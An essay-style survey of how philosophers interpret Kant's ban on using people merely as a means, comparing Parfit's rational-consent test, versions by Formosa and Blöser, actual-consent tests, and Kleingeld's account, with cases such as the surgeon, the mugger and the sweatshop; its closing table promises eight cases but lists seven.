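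On the mixed view, suppose White counts each of her own years as three of anyone else's. She values her loss at 120 years, which is less than 200, so she has reason to agree. If she counts each of her years as ten, she values her loss at 400 years and has reason to refuse. The patient would agree if he counted each of his years as two, but not if he counted it as three. Parfit denies that there are such exact weights, so the calculation only illustrates his claim that people can rationally choose either way.

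The verdicts differ between rows even though the facts about the train and the organs stay the same. If only self-interest gives people reasons, the bystander and the surgeon both use their victims merely as means, but on the other two theories neither does. So we can't get a verdict from the test without a theory of reasons, and philosophers disagree about reasons at least as much as about mere use.

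None of the three theories fits all the standard cases, either. The self-interest theory gives the usual verdict on the surgeon, but it also implies that a tennis player couldn't rationally agree to lose a title that she would benefit from winning. It implies that an escaped convict couldn't rationally agree to his arrest, so an officer who used him to deter others would be using him merely as a means. The impartial theory can permit the arrest, but it also permits what the surgeon does, and it even permits an officer to frame an innocent person if this prevents riots that would kill more people.

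Allowing the victim to refuse isn't enough for the mixed view to avoid both extremes, because the definition of mere use based on Parfit's principle requires only that she *could* consent. In the simplified calculation, she is always allowed to count her own years the same as everyone else's, so she can always agree to a use that does more good than harm. The test then condemns the surgeon only if the operation would do more harm than good. If each recipient gained just five years, for example, the total gain of 25 years wouldn't justify a loss of 40, and the patient couldn't rationally agree. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, would condemn the operation for the same reason. Parfit's real view is more cautious than the calculation, since he says only that we *often* have sufficient reason to do what is impartially best.

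This result is awkward because Kant's prohibition is supposed to protect the patient. According to the London Review of Books' review of *On What Matters*, many philosophers think Kant's formulas explain why people recoil from killing a man for his organs, but it isn't clear at first sight that the formulas rule out utilitarianism.

### What Parfit concludes

Parfit accepts that his principle permits the bystander to open the trapdoor. He starts with an easier case, in which the tide is rising around White on one rock and five people on another, and a single lifeboat can reach only one rock in time. White could rationally send it to the five. Next, he supposes that a train is heading for the five but could be switched into a tunnel where White is standing. She could rationally switch it, since dying this way would be no worse for her than drowning. For the same reason, she could rationally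 jump from the bridge. It makes no difference to her whether her death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. Parfit argues that if she could rationally kill herself to save the five, she could rationally consent to someone else killing her to save them.

The principle therefore permits the killing even if White in fact refuses. The argument doesn't depend on the train, so it applies equally to the surgeon, as long as his patient would have sufficient reason to die for five strangers. Parfit thinks such killings may well be wrong, but that neither Kant's requirement of consent nor his prohibition on mere use explains why.

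In *On What Matters*, Parfit says that some acts are wrong even though everyone could rationally consent to them. He also introduces a Rights Principle, on which people have rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. This principle could protect White and the patient. But their rights, rather than the rational consent test, would then explain why the acts were wrong, and a bystander deciding whether to open the trapdoor would have to work out what rights White had.

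The test would become circular if we defended it by arguing that White can't rationally consent because killing her would be wrong, and nobody has sufficient reason to agree to a wrong.

A better objection is that Parfit moves too quickly from jumping to being dropped. If White jumps, she decides what to do with her own life, but if the bystander opens the trapdoor, he decides for her. Parfit can answer that the decision would be hers, since we are supposing that she has the power to choose. But in the actual case she has no such power, and many people think that is what is wrong with dropping her.

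### Consent to being forced

Kant's own examples raise a similar problem. A wealthy lender might have sufficient reason to give his money to a desperate borrower, and a wealthy passer-by might have sufficient reason to give a poor mugger $100. Parfit replies that even if the victims could rationally give the money away, they couldn't rationally consent to being tricked or forced into handing it over.

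The reply commits Parfit to more than he wants. If people can never rationally consent to being treated without their consent, then every act that someone refuses fails the test. The Consent Principle would become what he calls the Veto Principle, on which it is wrong to treat people in any way that they do or would refuse. The rescuer in Earthquake would then have to let one stranger die if the other refused to lose his leg.

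To avoid this, Parfit revises the principle so that it depends on whether the person could rationally have given *unconditional* consent in advance, meaning consent she couldn't later withdraw. Before anaesthetics, patients could rationally agree to let a surgeon continue even if they begged him to stop, because they knew that pain would distort their judgment. The stranger in Earthquake could likewise tell the rescuer to save the other person's life even if the stranger later changed his mind. But people could hardly ever rationally give unconditional consent to sex, because whether someone consents at the time greatly affects the nature of what happens to her. The revised principle therefore condemns almost all rapes.

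The revision handles surgery and rape well, but it weakens Parfit's answer about robbery. If a man could rationally give up his leg for a stranger and waive the right to change his mind, a rich woman could surely do the same with $100. She might even want to commit herself in advance, knowing that she would be less generous later. So a poor mugger who robs her seems to satisfy the revised principle, provided he doesn't frighten or hurt her too much. Parfit could appeal to the harm that threats usually cause, but that would rule out only many muggings, not a false promise that a rich lender never discovers.

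Another difficulty is deciding what the mother would be choosing between. If the rich man's only options are to pay for the schools in return for her becoming his slave or to do nothing, she may have sufficient reason to accept. If he could also pay for the schools and leave her free, it seems she couldn't rationally choose slavery, because it would harm her far more than it would benefit him. Giving her "the power to choose" how he treats her suggests that all his options are open to her. But then the test requires him to consider his most generous options, which goes well beyond a ban on using her merely as a means.

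### Kantian theories of reasons

A Kantian might avoid these problems by replacing Parfit's theory of reasons with Kant's. According to *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (III)*, John Rawls thought that we can rationally consent to an act just when we could will the agent's maxim as a universal law. Because Kant calls his formulas statements of the same law, Rawls inferred that the Formula of Humanity couldn't add to the content of the others. His proposal settles the case of the false promise but, like O'Neill's appeal to universal laws, it makes the idea of consent nearly redundant. Parfit rejects the proposal because he thinks the Formula of Humanity does add something, though the commentary criticises him for assuming this without argument.

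As Kleingeld summarises it, Papadaki's version holds that all agents are "rationally compelled" to have the end of respecting humanity, and that you don't use someone merely as a means if she ought to consent to your using her. This lets Papadaki explain servility. A servile person may be willing to give up all his own plans, but he can't rationally give up the end of respecting humanity, including his own. The mother can't rationally agree to slavery either, however much her children would gain. Kerstein's combined test doesn't condemn either of these cases.

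The required end gives less guidance in the bridge case. Respecting humanity isn't the same as keeping as many people alive as possible, so it doesn't obviously require White to die for the five. But if she jumped to save them, few people would accuse her of failing to respect humanity. Perhaps she is permitted to consent but not required to. In that case, the bystander passes if the test is whether White *could* consent, but not if it is whether she *ought* to.

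Asking what people ought to agree to also protects the surgeon's patient, even on Parfit's mixed view of reasons, because the patient is morally permitted to refuse to die. But this can't be the whole test. Nobody is obliged to lend money to a neighbour or to wait on a particular customer, yet borrowers and customers usually do nothing wrong. So for most ways of using other people, their actual agreement must be enough.

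Paul Formosa's proposal from 2017, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combines the two kinds of consent. Using someone without her actual consent is using her merely as a means, except in three situations:

- She is not competent to consent.
- Reason requires her to consent, perhaps in order to preserve her life.
- Reason forbids her to consent, perhaps because she would become someone's slave.

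The third item is a puzzling exception, because enslaving someone who hasn't agreed to it is surely mere use. Formosa presumably means that the mother's agreement or refusal doesn't settle the matter, and that the rich man can't make slavery innocent by getting her to accept it.

This version condemns the surgeon as long as reason doesn't require his patient to die for others. It permits the rescue of the jogger, since she isn't competent to consent and, as Formosa argued in 2014, she would have a duty to preserve her rational capacities. The encyclopedia's objection is that it gives the wrong verdict on trivial uses, such as Cohen's example of using somebody's body to block the light. The person blocking the light is competent but hasn't consented, and reason neither requires nor forbids him to agree. The same is true of the pedestrians in their coats.

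In Claudia Blöser's version, from her 2024 comment on Kleingeld's work, we use the humanity in others as a mere means if they couldn't consent "on the basis of [their] intellectual selves". She relies on Kant's distinction between people as they appear in experience, with all their desires, and people considered purely as rational beings. In a passage Kleingeld quotes, she says that consent has normative power "when it is an expression of one's rational nature". The Formula of Humanity protects a person's humanity rather than whatever she happens to want, so it doesn't protect her refusal if she refuses only because she puts a private desire first.

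Blöser allows that the self we meet in experience may consent while the rational self disagrees. Kleingeld doubts that Kant's distinction between the two selves can support this, because Kant describes the self we meet in experience as the appearance of the rational self, which makes it odd to treat them as two parties who might disagree.

### The rich miser

Kleingeld's main objection to Blöser uses the case of a miser who has millions in the bank but refuses to give anything away. Somebody secretly takes $1,000 from him and spends it on food for a family in need. The miser objects strongly. But he has a duty to help people in need, so he could rationally consent, and his objection only expresses his love of money. On Blöser's view, then, the thief doesn't seem to use him merely as a means.

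Now suppose the thief robs a woman who already spends her money on good causes, and he wants to make himself richer. She couldn't rationally consent, so he does use her merely as a means. Whether stealing is wrong would then depend on the victim's character and the thief's plans for the money. Kleingeld concludes that the strict duty not to steal disappears, and that other strict duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, would too.

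One could accept this. Oliver Sensen, another of Kleingeld's critics, holds that people may take others' property against their will when this is necessary to save lives or meet basic needs. Unlike Blöser, he says they may do so even though they are using the owners merely as means. Many readers will agree with him about a parent who steals bread for a starving child, but Kant would not, because he condemned theft without exception.

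Another reply is that the miser's duty to help others doesn't imply that he must give $1,000 to this family today. Kant thinks that everyone must adopt a maxim of helping others, so the miser does wrong by refusing to help anyone. But as Kleingeld herself explains, this duty doesn't specify when, whom or how to help. So if the test requires that the victim *ought* to consent, as in Papadaki's version, the miser's general duty doesn't show that the thief passes the test. Formosa can say the same. The reply is less useful to Blöser, whose condition is that the victim *could* rationally consent, since giving the money to the family is certainly one rational way for the miser to do his duty.

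Blöser might do better to specify what the miser's rational self would agree to. The miser could rationally accept a tax that paid for food for the poor without accepting that anyone with a good cause may take his savings. If everyone with a good cause did so, nobody's property would be secure, including the property of the poor. This restores a ban on theft wherever the state looks after people in need, as Kant thought a just state should. It is less clear what the miser could rationally refuse where the state provides no such help and the family will otherwise starve.

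It won't help Blöser to say that robbing the miser isn't mere use but is wrong for some other reason. This would preserve a strict duty not to steal, but it would exempt some thefts from the prohibition on mere use, and Kant thought that prohibition clearly covered attacks on property.

### Whether Kant meant rational consent

Kleingeld also objects that no passage supports rational consent in particular. Kant never says that people may kill, steal or make false promises if their victims could rationally agree. He does say that the lender "cannot possibly" agree, but this fits other readings too. As Kleingeld points out in her reply to critics, people who couldn't possibly consent also don't actually consent. She asks defenders of rational consent to find positive evidence for it, and to explain why Kant so often insists on actual consent, as when he discusses loans and servants.

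The best evidence for the rational consent reading may be the passage where Kant requires every will to be in *Einstimmung*, or harmony, with the autonomy of the rational being it uses. For Kant, autonomy is the capacity of reason to give itself laws, so harmony with it could mean acting in ways the other person's reason could endorse, rather than ways she has agreed to. Defenders of this reading could add that rational people would normally insist on a say in whether somebody borrows their money or employs them, which would explain why actual consent matters in those cases.

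This is a reasonable interpretation, but it doesn't favour Parfit's theory of reasons. Nothing in the passage suggests that a person exercising autonomy would endorse whatever does the most good. The interpretation also makes the test harder to apply to the surgeon, because a patient exercising autonomy might insist on a say about his organs at least as firmly as about his money.

### The power to say no

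Ordinarily, people can use consent at their discretion to permit an act that would otherwise wrong them. A patient who agrees to an operation gives the surgeon permission to cut her, and she can withhold that permission for good reasons, bad reasons or none. Fahmy objects that accounts of rational consent abandon this power by letting people's rational commitments settle what others may do to them, even when they say no.

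She makes the point with Formosa's treatment of the jogger. If a rescuer may give her CPR because she has a duty to preserve her life, then he may also force treatment on a conscious adult who has the same duty but refuses treatment. Kant opposes this. He distinguishes duties of right, such as paying one's debts, which others may enforce, from ethical duties, which others may not. The duty to preserve one's own life is an ethical duty, as is the miser's duty to help the poor.

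Parfit can answer part of this objection. He admits that his principle may seem too paternalistic when an act affects only one person, and his Rights Principle gives people control over some of what others may do to them. But then the power to refuse comes from the Rights Principle rather than from rational consent.

Formosa could limit his second exception to duties that others are entitled to enforce. An escaped convict would have to accept his arrest, because the police may compel him to serve his sentence. A conscious patient could still refuse CPR, and the miser could keep any money he didn't owe in tax. The unconscious jogger would still be covered because she isn't competent to consent. This gives believable verdicts in all four cases. But the officer would have to know which of the convict's duties she may enforce before she could tell whether she was using him merely as a means.

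## Actual consent: whether agreement given or withheld settles the matter

A conscious patient can refuse CPR even without a good reason. This suggests a simpler kind of test, which depends on what people have actually agreed to rather than what they could or should agree to.

Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds a simple consent test in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Under this test, anyone who uses another person without her consent uses her merely as a means, so innocent uses without consent count against it. The test is easily confused with the converse claim that anyone who has the other person's consent is *not* using her merely as a means. Wrongful uses to which the victim consented count against that claim.

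The simple test gives the usual verdict on the false promise, the mugging and the surgeon, whatever the victims want. It even covers the altruistic patient and the indulgent uncle, who are hard cases for end-sharing tests, because neither man agreed.

There is also good evidence that Kant cared about actual agreement. Kleingeld points out that in the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant requires both parties to a loan to declare their will, and repeatedly says that employers need their servants' consent. Martin Sticker replies that in the same book Kant describes parents as bringing a child into the world "without his consent", and doesn't think procreation is wrong. But this shows only that people may do some things to others without consent. Parents needn't be using their child, so the passage is a problem for the simple test only if they had the child for some purpose, such as to help on the farm.

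### Uses that need no permission

Pallikkathayil offers a better counterexample, in which an observer judges the weather by pedestrians' coats. None of the pedestrians has agreed to this, so the test implies that the observer uses them merely as means. Pallikkathayil argues that the test goes wrong because people's dealings can be uncooperative without being manipulative.

People who go out in public arguably give tacit consent to being looked at, but a pedestrian can still explicitly refuse. Suppose he notices the observer and shouts that he doesn't want her using his coat as a thermometer. It might be polite for her to look at somebody else, but it is hard to believe that she wrongs him by glancing at his coat again.

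Another reply is that she uses only information about the pedestrians, not the pedestrians themselves. That reply doesn't help with G. A. Cohen's case of standing in another person's shade, which does involve using that person's body. The person casting the shade hasn't agreed to this but has no obvious complaint.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that consent permits acts that would otherwise violate someone's rights, and standing in the shade a stranger casts doesn't violate his rights. Missing consent therefore seems to matter only when the person using someone needed it, and we can't use the simple test to determine when that is.

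### Formosa's exceptions

Formosa keeps the simple test but makes exceptions for people who aren't competent to consent, and for cases in which reason requires or forbids consent. The first exception covers emergencies like one Kerstein describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A patient arrives at a hospital unconscious and severely injured. The physician judges that only an experimental treatment could save his life, so she uses him in a study of a new technique for preventing blood loss. By the simple test, she uses him merely as a means. Formosa's version avoids this conclusion because the patient can't consent.

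As stated, though, the exception covers too much. Someone unconscious from a "date rape" drug isn't competent to consent either, so Formosa's version doesn't rule out assault by a stranger. Nor does it rule out a physician trying out a procedure on an unconscious patient whom it can't possibly help. Formosa would presumably say that the victims couldn't rationally agree to such treatment, but then the verdicts depend on rational consent again.

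Kleingeld, by contrast, thinks the physician may presume that the patient consents to the treatment if it is the only way to save his life, unless there is evidence that he doesn't. This presumption doesn't extend to the study. Kleingeld notes that researchers ordinarily ask for consent to the study as soon as possible and exclude the patient's data if he refuses.

Kleingeld's solution is narrower than Formosa's exception, and better, since nobody may presume that a drugged man agrees to an assault. But presumed consent isn't actual consent. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* (1998) calls the distinction between actual and hypothetical consent one of the most fundamental in the subject. Hebrew University's *Flawed Consent* accepts that people can consent tacitly, but calls it much more controversial to substitute hypothetical consent for actual consent. Kleingeld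 defends presuming consent as morally better than the alternatives, such as letting people die unless there is clear proof that they want to live. So even she doesn't think that a lack of actual consent settles every case.

Formosa's version is wrong about the coats and the shade, and it also seems to imply that the baker acts wrongly when he reads his rival's prices and undercuts her.

An extra exception for trivial uses wouldn't solve the problem. The baker might put his rival out of business, which is not trivial, and still do her no wrong. Borrowing a neighbour's ladder for five minutes is trivial, but the neighbour is entitled to be asked.

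### The mother's agreement

The main counterexample to the converse claim is Nancy Davis's case of the mother who accepts slavery. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein considers a careful version of the claim, which requires consent to be voluntary and informed. Consent is voluntary if nobody coerces the person into giving it, and informed if she understands how someone will use her and for what purposes.

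The mother meets both conditions, since the rich man neither deceives nor threatens her. She is even better off by her own standards if she cares more about her children's education than about her freedom. The converse claim therefore implies that he doesn't use her merely as a means.

One reply is that she doesn't agree voluntarily, because her poverty leaves her no real choice. This isn't very convincing in Davis's version of the story, where the mother isn't destitute and nobody will starve if she refuses. If her consent isn't voluntary, it is hard to see how a father who takes a gruelling job on an oil rig to pay the same fees does so voluntarily.

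A better reply is that a slave, unlike a servant, can't refuse an order and leave. If the mother one day refuses to scrub the floor and the rich man makes her do it, he uses her without her actual consent, whatever she agreed to years earlier. Maastricht University's *What is coercion?* (2025) goes further and claims that nobody can follow orders and consent at the same time. That is too strong, because an employee who sweeps a floor on her manager's instructions can still be consenting as long as she is free to resign, which the mother isn't.

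This reply works only if she changes her mind. She might obey willingly for twenty years, so the rich man never has to force her. Many people would still think he was using her merely as a means.

We could instead say he wrongs her in some other way. In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, Valdman argues that exploitation is only sometimes wrong, and that familiar rules against harming, coercing or using people can't fully explain why. The rich man might be taking unfair advantage of the mother, or degrading her in a way she has no power to permit.

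This preserves the converse claim, but it means giving up the usual verdict that he uses her merely as a means. It also fits badly with a passage Sticker cites, in which Kant tells people not to make themselves mere means for others. If people can make themselves mere means by what they agree to, then someone can consent and still be used merely as a means.

### What makes consent genuine

People arguing about real cases usually disagree about whether an agreement counts as consent. O'Neill objected to relying on actual consent because people are often deceived or manipulated into agreeing. Kleingeld replies that a test can require genuine consent, though she concedes that defining genuine consent may not fully solve the problem in practice.

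Kleingeld's own conditions include a requirement that the person know which end the agent wants him to serve, how the agent plans to use him, and what this will require him to do. If he had to know all the agent's aims, very few transactions would qualify. In one of Kant's examples, a client uses a mason to build a house, while the mason uses the client to earn money. The mason can surely consent to the work without knowing that the client wants the house in order to annoy his brother.

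On the other hand, a woman who lends a stranger her ladder to clean his gutters hasn't agreed to help him burgle a house. He hides his aim because he knows she would refuse if he told her. Her kind of ignorance may be the kind that matters, and it is also what is wrong with the false promise. But the line isn't perfectly clear, because the client might keep quiet only because the mason is a friend of his brother's, and it isn't obvious that he owes the mason an explanation.

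Kleingeld also requires the person consenting to be mature and mentally competent. How much competence he needs depends on what he is agreeing to, since a man can be too drunk to agree to surgery but sober enough to agree to lend his umbrella.

Consent needn't be explicit. According to work from Hebrew University, saying "I hereby consent" is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent. Someone who sits down in a barber's chair and asks for nothing unusual has agreed to a haircut. People can also agree to a general arrangement without agreeing to each part of it separately, as a new employee does when she accepts a range of tasks that nobody has listed.

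General consent might even cover an arrest. Kleingeld argues that in Kant's later political theory, state coercion rests partly on actual consent to the laws by "active" citizens, those with a vote. But an escaped convict may never have had a vote, or may have voted against the law he broke. He also can't call off his arrest, whereas a patient who has signed a general consent form can usually still call off her operation. So before relying on general consent, we need to know which agreements people are free to withdraw from.

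### Expensive water and cheap labour

Freedom from pressure is the hardest condition to state. In *Unfair Trade, Exploitation, and Below-Subsistence Wages*, Dänzer considers how threats, offers and circumstances can each affect whether consent is voluntary. A mugger's threat clearly makes the victim's agreement worthless. It is less clear whether agreement counts when a desperate person accepts an offer that profits the person making it.

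Blöser objects that Kleingeld's theory, which relies on actual consent, can't properly criticise the exploitation of people who agree to buy overpriced water or work in sweatshops. Suppose a storm has cut off a town's water supply, and the only seller charges $40 for a bottle that normally costs $1. A thirsty man agrees to pay. He knows the price and what he is buying, and the seller would have let him walk away.

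Kleingeld replies that these agreements aren't genuine. The seller and the sweatshop owner know that people have no other way to get water or an income, and deliberately take advantage of this. Kleingeld therefore regards the consent as coerced, although she accepts that this is debatable.

But a lack of alternatives can't be enough to make consent coerced. Suppose another seller had reached the town first and charged the usual $1. The thirsty man would have had just as little choice about buying from her. If that makes his consent spurious, then the simple test implies that she, too, uses him merely as a means, even though her price and motives differ from the other seller's.

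Kleingeld might say that the pressure comes from the seller's terms, not from the buyer's thirst. Whether those terms are coercive depends on what we compare them with. If the buyer refuses to pay $40, he is no worse off than if he had never met the seller, so by that comparison she doesn't coerce him. But we could instead compare his situation with what he is entitled to. If the seller owes him water at a fair price, her demand for $40 is a threat to withhold what she owes him.

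This explains why only the expensive sale is coercive. It also means we must know what sellers owe their customers before we can tell whether the customers have genuinely consented. Kleingeld's reply seems to rely on such a judgment already, since she calls the prices exploitive and the income undue. Hyams (2011), in *When consent doesn't work*, also appeals to rights to explain the limits of what consent can make legitimate.

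Sweatshops are more complicated, because the word covers several kinds of abuse. Sticker uses a definition on which workers typically face at least two problems from a list:

- pay for a 48-hour week that is below the country's poverty line
- systematic forced overtime
- health and safety risks caused by negligence or disregard for workers
- coercion
- systematic deception that puts workers at risk
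- underpayment of earnings

A factory that deceives or coerces its workers uses them without genuine consent. The disputed case is a factory that openly offers unpleasant work at very low pay to people who want it. Sticker notes that sweatshop jobs typically offer better pay and conditions than the alternatives, such as scavenging for food, and that people go to great lengths to get them. He still considers sweatshop labour a clear case of exploitation, and he holds that exploiting people is a way of treating them as mere means. He concludes that consent can't distinguish exploitative from non-exploitative work. Kleingeld also condemns sweatshops, but on the grounds that the workers don't genuinely consent.

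An article from Maastricht University describes a much stricter standard for consent in markets. Suppose a sweatshop could pay its workers up to $10 a day and stay in business, they would accept $4, and it offers them $5. By this standard, they can genuinely consent only at $10. But the same reasoning seems to apply to any shop that insists on charging more than the lowest price it would accept. Its customers wouldn't genuinely consent either, so the simple test would imply that ordinary shopkeepers use them merely as means. The article avoids this conclusion by denying that a lack of consent shows that the sweatshop operators did anything wrong. Anyone who accepts such a strict standard has to give up the simple test.

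One could also accept that the workers consent and explain the wrong of low pay differently. Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, argues that a duty of beneficence requires employers to pay enough to meet their employees' basic needs. How much employers must do depends on how far their employees rely on them and on what it is reasonable to ask of an employer.

Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that exploitation matters morally. Kates rejects the view that exploiting people can't be worse than not dealing with them at all when the arrangement is voluntary, benefits both sides and harms no one else. If the workers really do consent and benefit, though, it may seem strange to blame the factory owner more than a business that offers them nothing.

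The mere-means prohibition distinguishes between the two businesses, because only the factory owner uses the workers. But the other business may still treat poor people badly. Sticker points out that many of the world's poorest people are of no use to anyone rich enough to exploit them. He therefore proposes a separate prohibition on treating people as "mere things", which would cover indifference to people's needs.

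### Agreement that makes no difference

A person may be used merely as a means even if they genuinely consent. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who selects members of a persecuted ethnic group for dangerous medical experiments. One of them, a radical utilitarian, genuinely consents because he believes that the benefits to humanity will outweigh his own agony. The dictator had assumed that nobody would agree, and she laughs with contempt when she hears that he has. If genuine consent were enough to rule out using someone merely as a means, she would be using all her victims merely as means except him. Kleingeld finds this odd, because the dictator treats him in the same way as the others and for the same reason.

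Kerstein gives a less extreme example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An elderly salesman thinks his company is keeping its latest sales leads from him. He tells the office manager that unless she gets them for him, he will reveal to everyone that she is a lesbian. Almost everyone already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads anyway. She takes the threat for a bad joke and agrees to fetch them. Her consent is informed, and it is voluntary because the threat has no effect on her. Some philosophers think he still uses her merely as a means, while others think he shows a bad attitude but does nothing wrong.

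Kerstein suggests that a test could depend on whether the user can reasonably *believe* that the other person has given voluntary, informed consent. The salesman has good reason to believe that he has coerced the office manager, so her consent wouldn't clear him. But this change doesn't help with the dictator. Once she hears that the utilitarian has agreed, she has good reason to believe that he consents, yet she would have experimented on him even if he had refused.

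## Consent as a condition the agent must set: Kleingeld's account

On Kleingeld's account, the user must let the other person's consent decide whether the use goes ahead, so it isn't enough that the person happens to consent. The dictator who experiments on prisoners would have used the radical utilitarian whether or not he agreed, and Kleingeld thinks this is why his consent doesn't improve the dictator's conduct.

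### Three questions

Kleingeld's 2020 definition gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. One person uses another merely as a means if and only if she uses him for her own ends without making this depend, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine actual consent to serving that end in that way. We can apply the definition by asking three questions in order:

1. Is she using him as a means? If not, she can't be using him merely as a means.
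2. Does she make the use depend on his genuine actual consent to it? If not, she uses him merely as a means.
3. Does she do so as a matter of moral principle? If her only reason is something else, such as convenience, she still uses him merely as a means.

Suppose a restaurant owner wants a waiter to work at a New Year's Eve party, but he would rather stay at home. If she treats his consent as a condition, she accepts his refusal. She can find someone who is willing, hold the party on another night or drop the idea. People can't simply drop an end that morality requires, but they still have to find an acceptable way of pursuing it. Someone who tricks an egoist into giving to charity therefore uses him merely as a means, even if he ought to have given.

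Kleingeld describes the condition as a "general rider on one's practical reasoning", so the owner needn't think about it every time she plans the week's shifts. She can satisfy it even on days when nobody objects and the question never comes up.

In her 2024 reply to critics, Kleingeld connects this to Kant's idea of freedom as independence from compulsion by another person's arbitrary choice. She places Kant in the republican tradition of political theory, which contrasts freedom with slavery and other kinds of subjection to one person's power. This helps explain why consent must be a constraint on the user. In an example from her earlier article, a slaveholder lets his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day. They get what they want, but only because he chooses to allow it, and he could change his mind.

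### The evidence in Kant

Defenders of possible consent concentrate on Kant's claim that the lender "cannot possibly assent" to the false promise. Kleingeld points out that this claim comes in the second of two sentences. In the first, Kant says that the borrower would use the lender without the lender's containing the end. In the second, which begins with "For," he explains why: the lender can't agree to a plan that the borrower is hiding from him. On this reading, the use is wrong because the lender's consent is missing, and the impossibility of consent only explains why it is missing.

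This makes good sense of "For", but it doesn't settle much. Kant's first sentence mentions the end but not assent, so it describes a lack of consent only if containing someone's end means consenting to serve it. Korsgaard could also agree that Kant is giving an explanation, but say he is explaining why the use is wrong.

The best evidence that Kant meant actual consent comes from the Feyerabend lectures on natural law, which he taught while he was writing the *Groundwork*. According to the transcript, he said that a servant with whom he makes a contract must also be an end and not merely a means, and then added, "He must also will it." This connects the language of the formula directly with what the servant actually wills. But Kant didn't write the transcript, and the German sentence, *Er muß auch wollen*, has no word for "it", so the translation is slightly more definite than the original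 about what the servant must agree to.

Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) supports the same reading. There he says that servants may be used only under a contract they are free to end. Kleingeld takes this requirement to cover any use of another person's powers or property. If a lender hasn't genuinely agreed to a loan, taking his money is misappropriation rather than a loan.

This is firm evidence that Kant thought employers and borrowers need actual consent. It is weaker evidence about the meaning of "merely as a means", because the need for a contract could come from people's rights over their work and property. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn adds that Kant uses no consent condition when he derives ethical duties in the second half of the same book. Kant usually argues directly from the formula to the duty, then discusses possible exceptions.

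Kleingeld bases her claim that the prohibition concerns the agent's reasoning mainly on *Groundwork* 4:436. There Kant restates the formula as a requirement that a rational being "must serve in every maxim as the limiting condition" on ends that people are free to choose. In 2024 Kleingeld came to prefer the translation "for every maxim" to "in every maxim", which fits her view that the condition applies to maxims without having to appear in them. Nearby, Kant says that rational beings must underlie all maxims as the highest limiting condition in the use of all means.

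Sensen disagrees because he thinks the formula is about outward conduct, and that people's maxims matter, if at all, only among friends, family and close associates. Kleingeld replies that Kant's other formulas also govern maxims, and that Kant's fourth example, the man who won't help people in need, isn't about friends or family. Her reading is stronger, since Kant himself restates the formula Sensen is interpreting at 4:436.

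Kant doesn't mention consent at Groundwork 4:436. In the passages about servants and loans, the other person must agree, while in the passages about maxims, rational beings must limit what an agent does. Kleingeld connects them by contrasting persons with things. An owner alone decides how to use a thing, but persons have freedom of their own, so whether he may use them must also be up to them. This inference is plausible, but a defender of rational consent could accept the contrast and interpret the limit differently.

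Kant comes closest to joining the two ideas when he requires every will to be in *Einstimmung* with the autonomy of the rational being it uses. This requirement would nearly match Kleingeld's definition if *Einstimmung* meant "consent" here, but "harmony" is the more natural translation.

Kleingeld's definition also fits badly with Kant's views on sex. Suppose two unmarried people have sex, and each would stop if the other wanted to, because each believes that nobody may use another person without consent. By Kleingeld's definition, neither uses the other merely as a means, but Kant thought that both do. Most readers will think the definition is right and Kant was wrong, but Kleingeld presents the definition as an interpretation of Kant.

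### Prisoners who volunteer

Under this definition, the dictator clearly uses all the prisoners merely as means, because she doesn't limit her experiments to people who consent. This includes the utilitarian who agreed, since his agreement doesn't change how she reasons.

Blöser proposes a harder version in her comment on Kleingeld's article. The dictator decides to experiment only on people who consent, because she is confident of finding enough utilitarians. Blöser thinks the dictator still uses them merely as means, and that Kleingeld's account can't explain why. Her comment was one of three that appeared with Kleingeld's reply in a German journal of moral philosophy, in an issue introduced by *Editorial* (Bagattini, Beier and colleagues, 2024).

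Kleingeld answers that Blöser has left out the requirement of moral principle. Blöser's dictator seems to prefer volunteers because they put up less resistance, and she doesn't think she needs her victims' permission. Neither does the dictator Kleingeld had already imagined in 2020, who chooses volunteers because she finds it funny and would select the loudest protesters instead if she felt like it.

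This answers the example but not Blöser's underlying complaint that people can consent to being used merely as means. Suppose a promoter stages fights to the death. He accepts only well-informed volunteers and stops a fight as soon as anyone wants to leave, because he sincerely believes that nobody may use people without their consent. By Kleingeld's definition, he doesn't use the fighters merely as means.

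Kleingeld can still say that the promoter acts wrongly, because she holds that avoiding mere use is necessary but not sufficient for acting permissibly. She also holds that people shouldn't agree to degrading uses, such as slavery, and that others shouldn't ask them to. But these requirements aren't part of her definition of mere use, so she has to say that the promoter wrongs the fighters in some other way.

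Blöser also worries that the extra requirements make the account less useful as a guide. Kleingeld thinks they make it more concrete, because everyone is conscious of having duties to themselves and knows that others have them too. The requirements may make the account more concrete about fights to the death, but people who agree completely about consent can still disagree about whether commercial surrogacy is degrading.

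The definition works better for slavery. Previous tests struggled with the mother who becomes a rich man's slave and then obeys willingly for twenty years. Kleingeld argues that if a master used someone only when she consented, she would no longer be his slave. So by taking the mother as a slave, the rich man adopts the principle of using her whether or not she consents. He uses her merely as a means from the first day, even if he never has to force her. If he hired her as a housekeeper and accepted that she could leave, the verdict would rightly change.

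Kant didn't always apply the prohibition to slavery. Kleingeld says there is clear evidence that he defended the enslavement of Africans and indigenous peoples of the Americas in the period when he wrote the *Groundwork*. She argues that he gave up his racial hierarchy in the mid-1790s. Kant's judgments about particular cases are therefore an uncertain guide to what the prohibition implies, which also weakens Kahn's argument from Kant's views on sex.

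### The standard cases

The table applies Kleingeld's definition to the eight standard cases.

| Case | Is the agent using the person? | Does the agent make the use depend on consent, as a matter of principle? | Merely as a means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | Yes | No. The borrower hides what the lender would have to agree to. | Yes |
| Mugging | Yes | No. The mugger will take the money anyway. | Yes |
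| Surgeon | Yes | No. He operates against the patient's will. | Yes |
| Mother | Yes | No. The rich man takes her on as a slave. | Yes |
| Jogger | No, according to Kleingeld | The question doesn't arise. | No |
| Competitor | Perhaps | Yes, if she would respect her opponent's wish to withdraw. | No |
| Coats | Yes | No. The observer looks without asking. | Yes |
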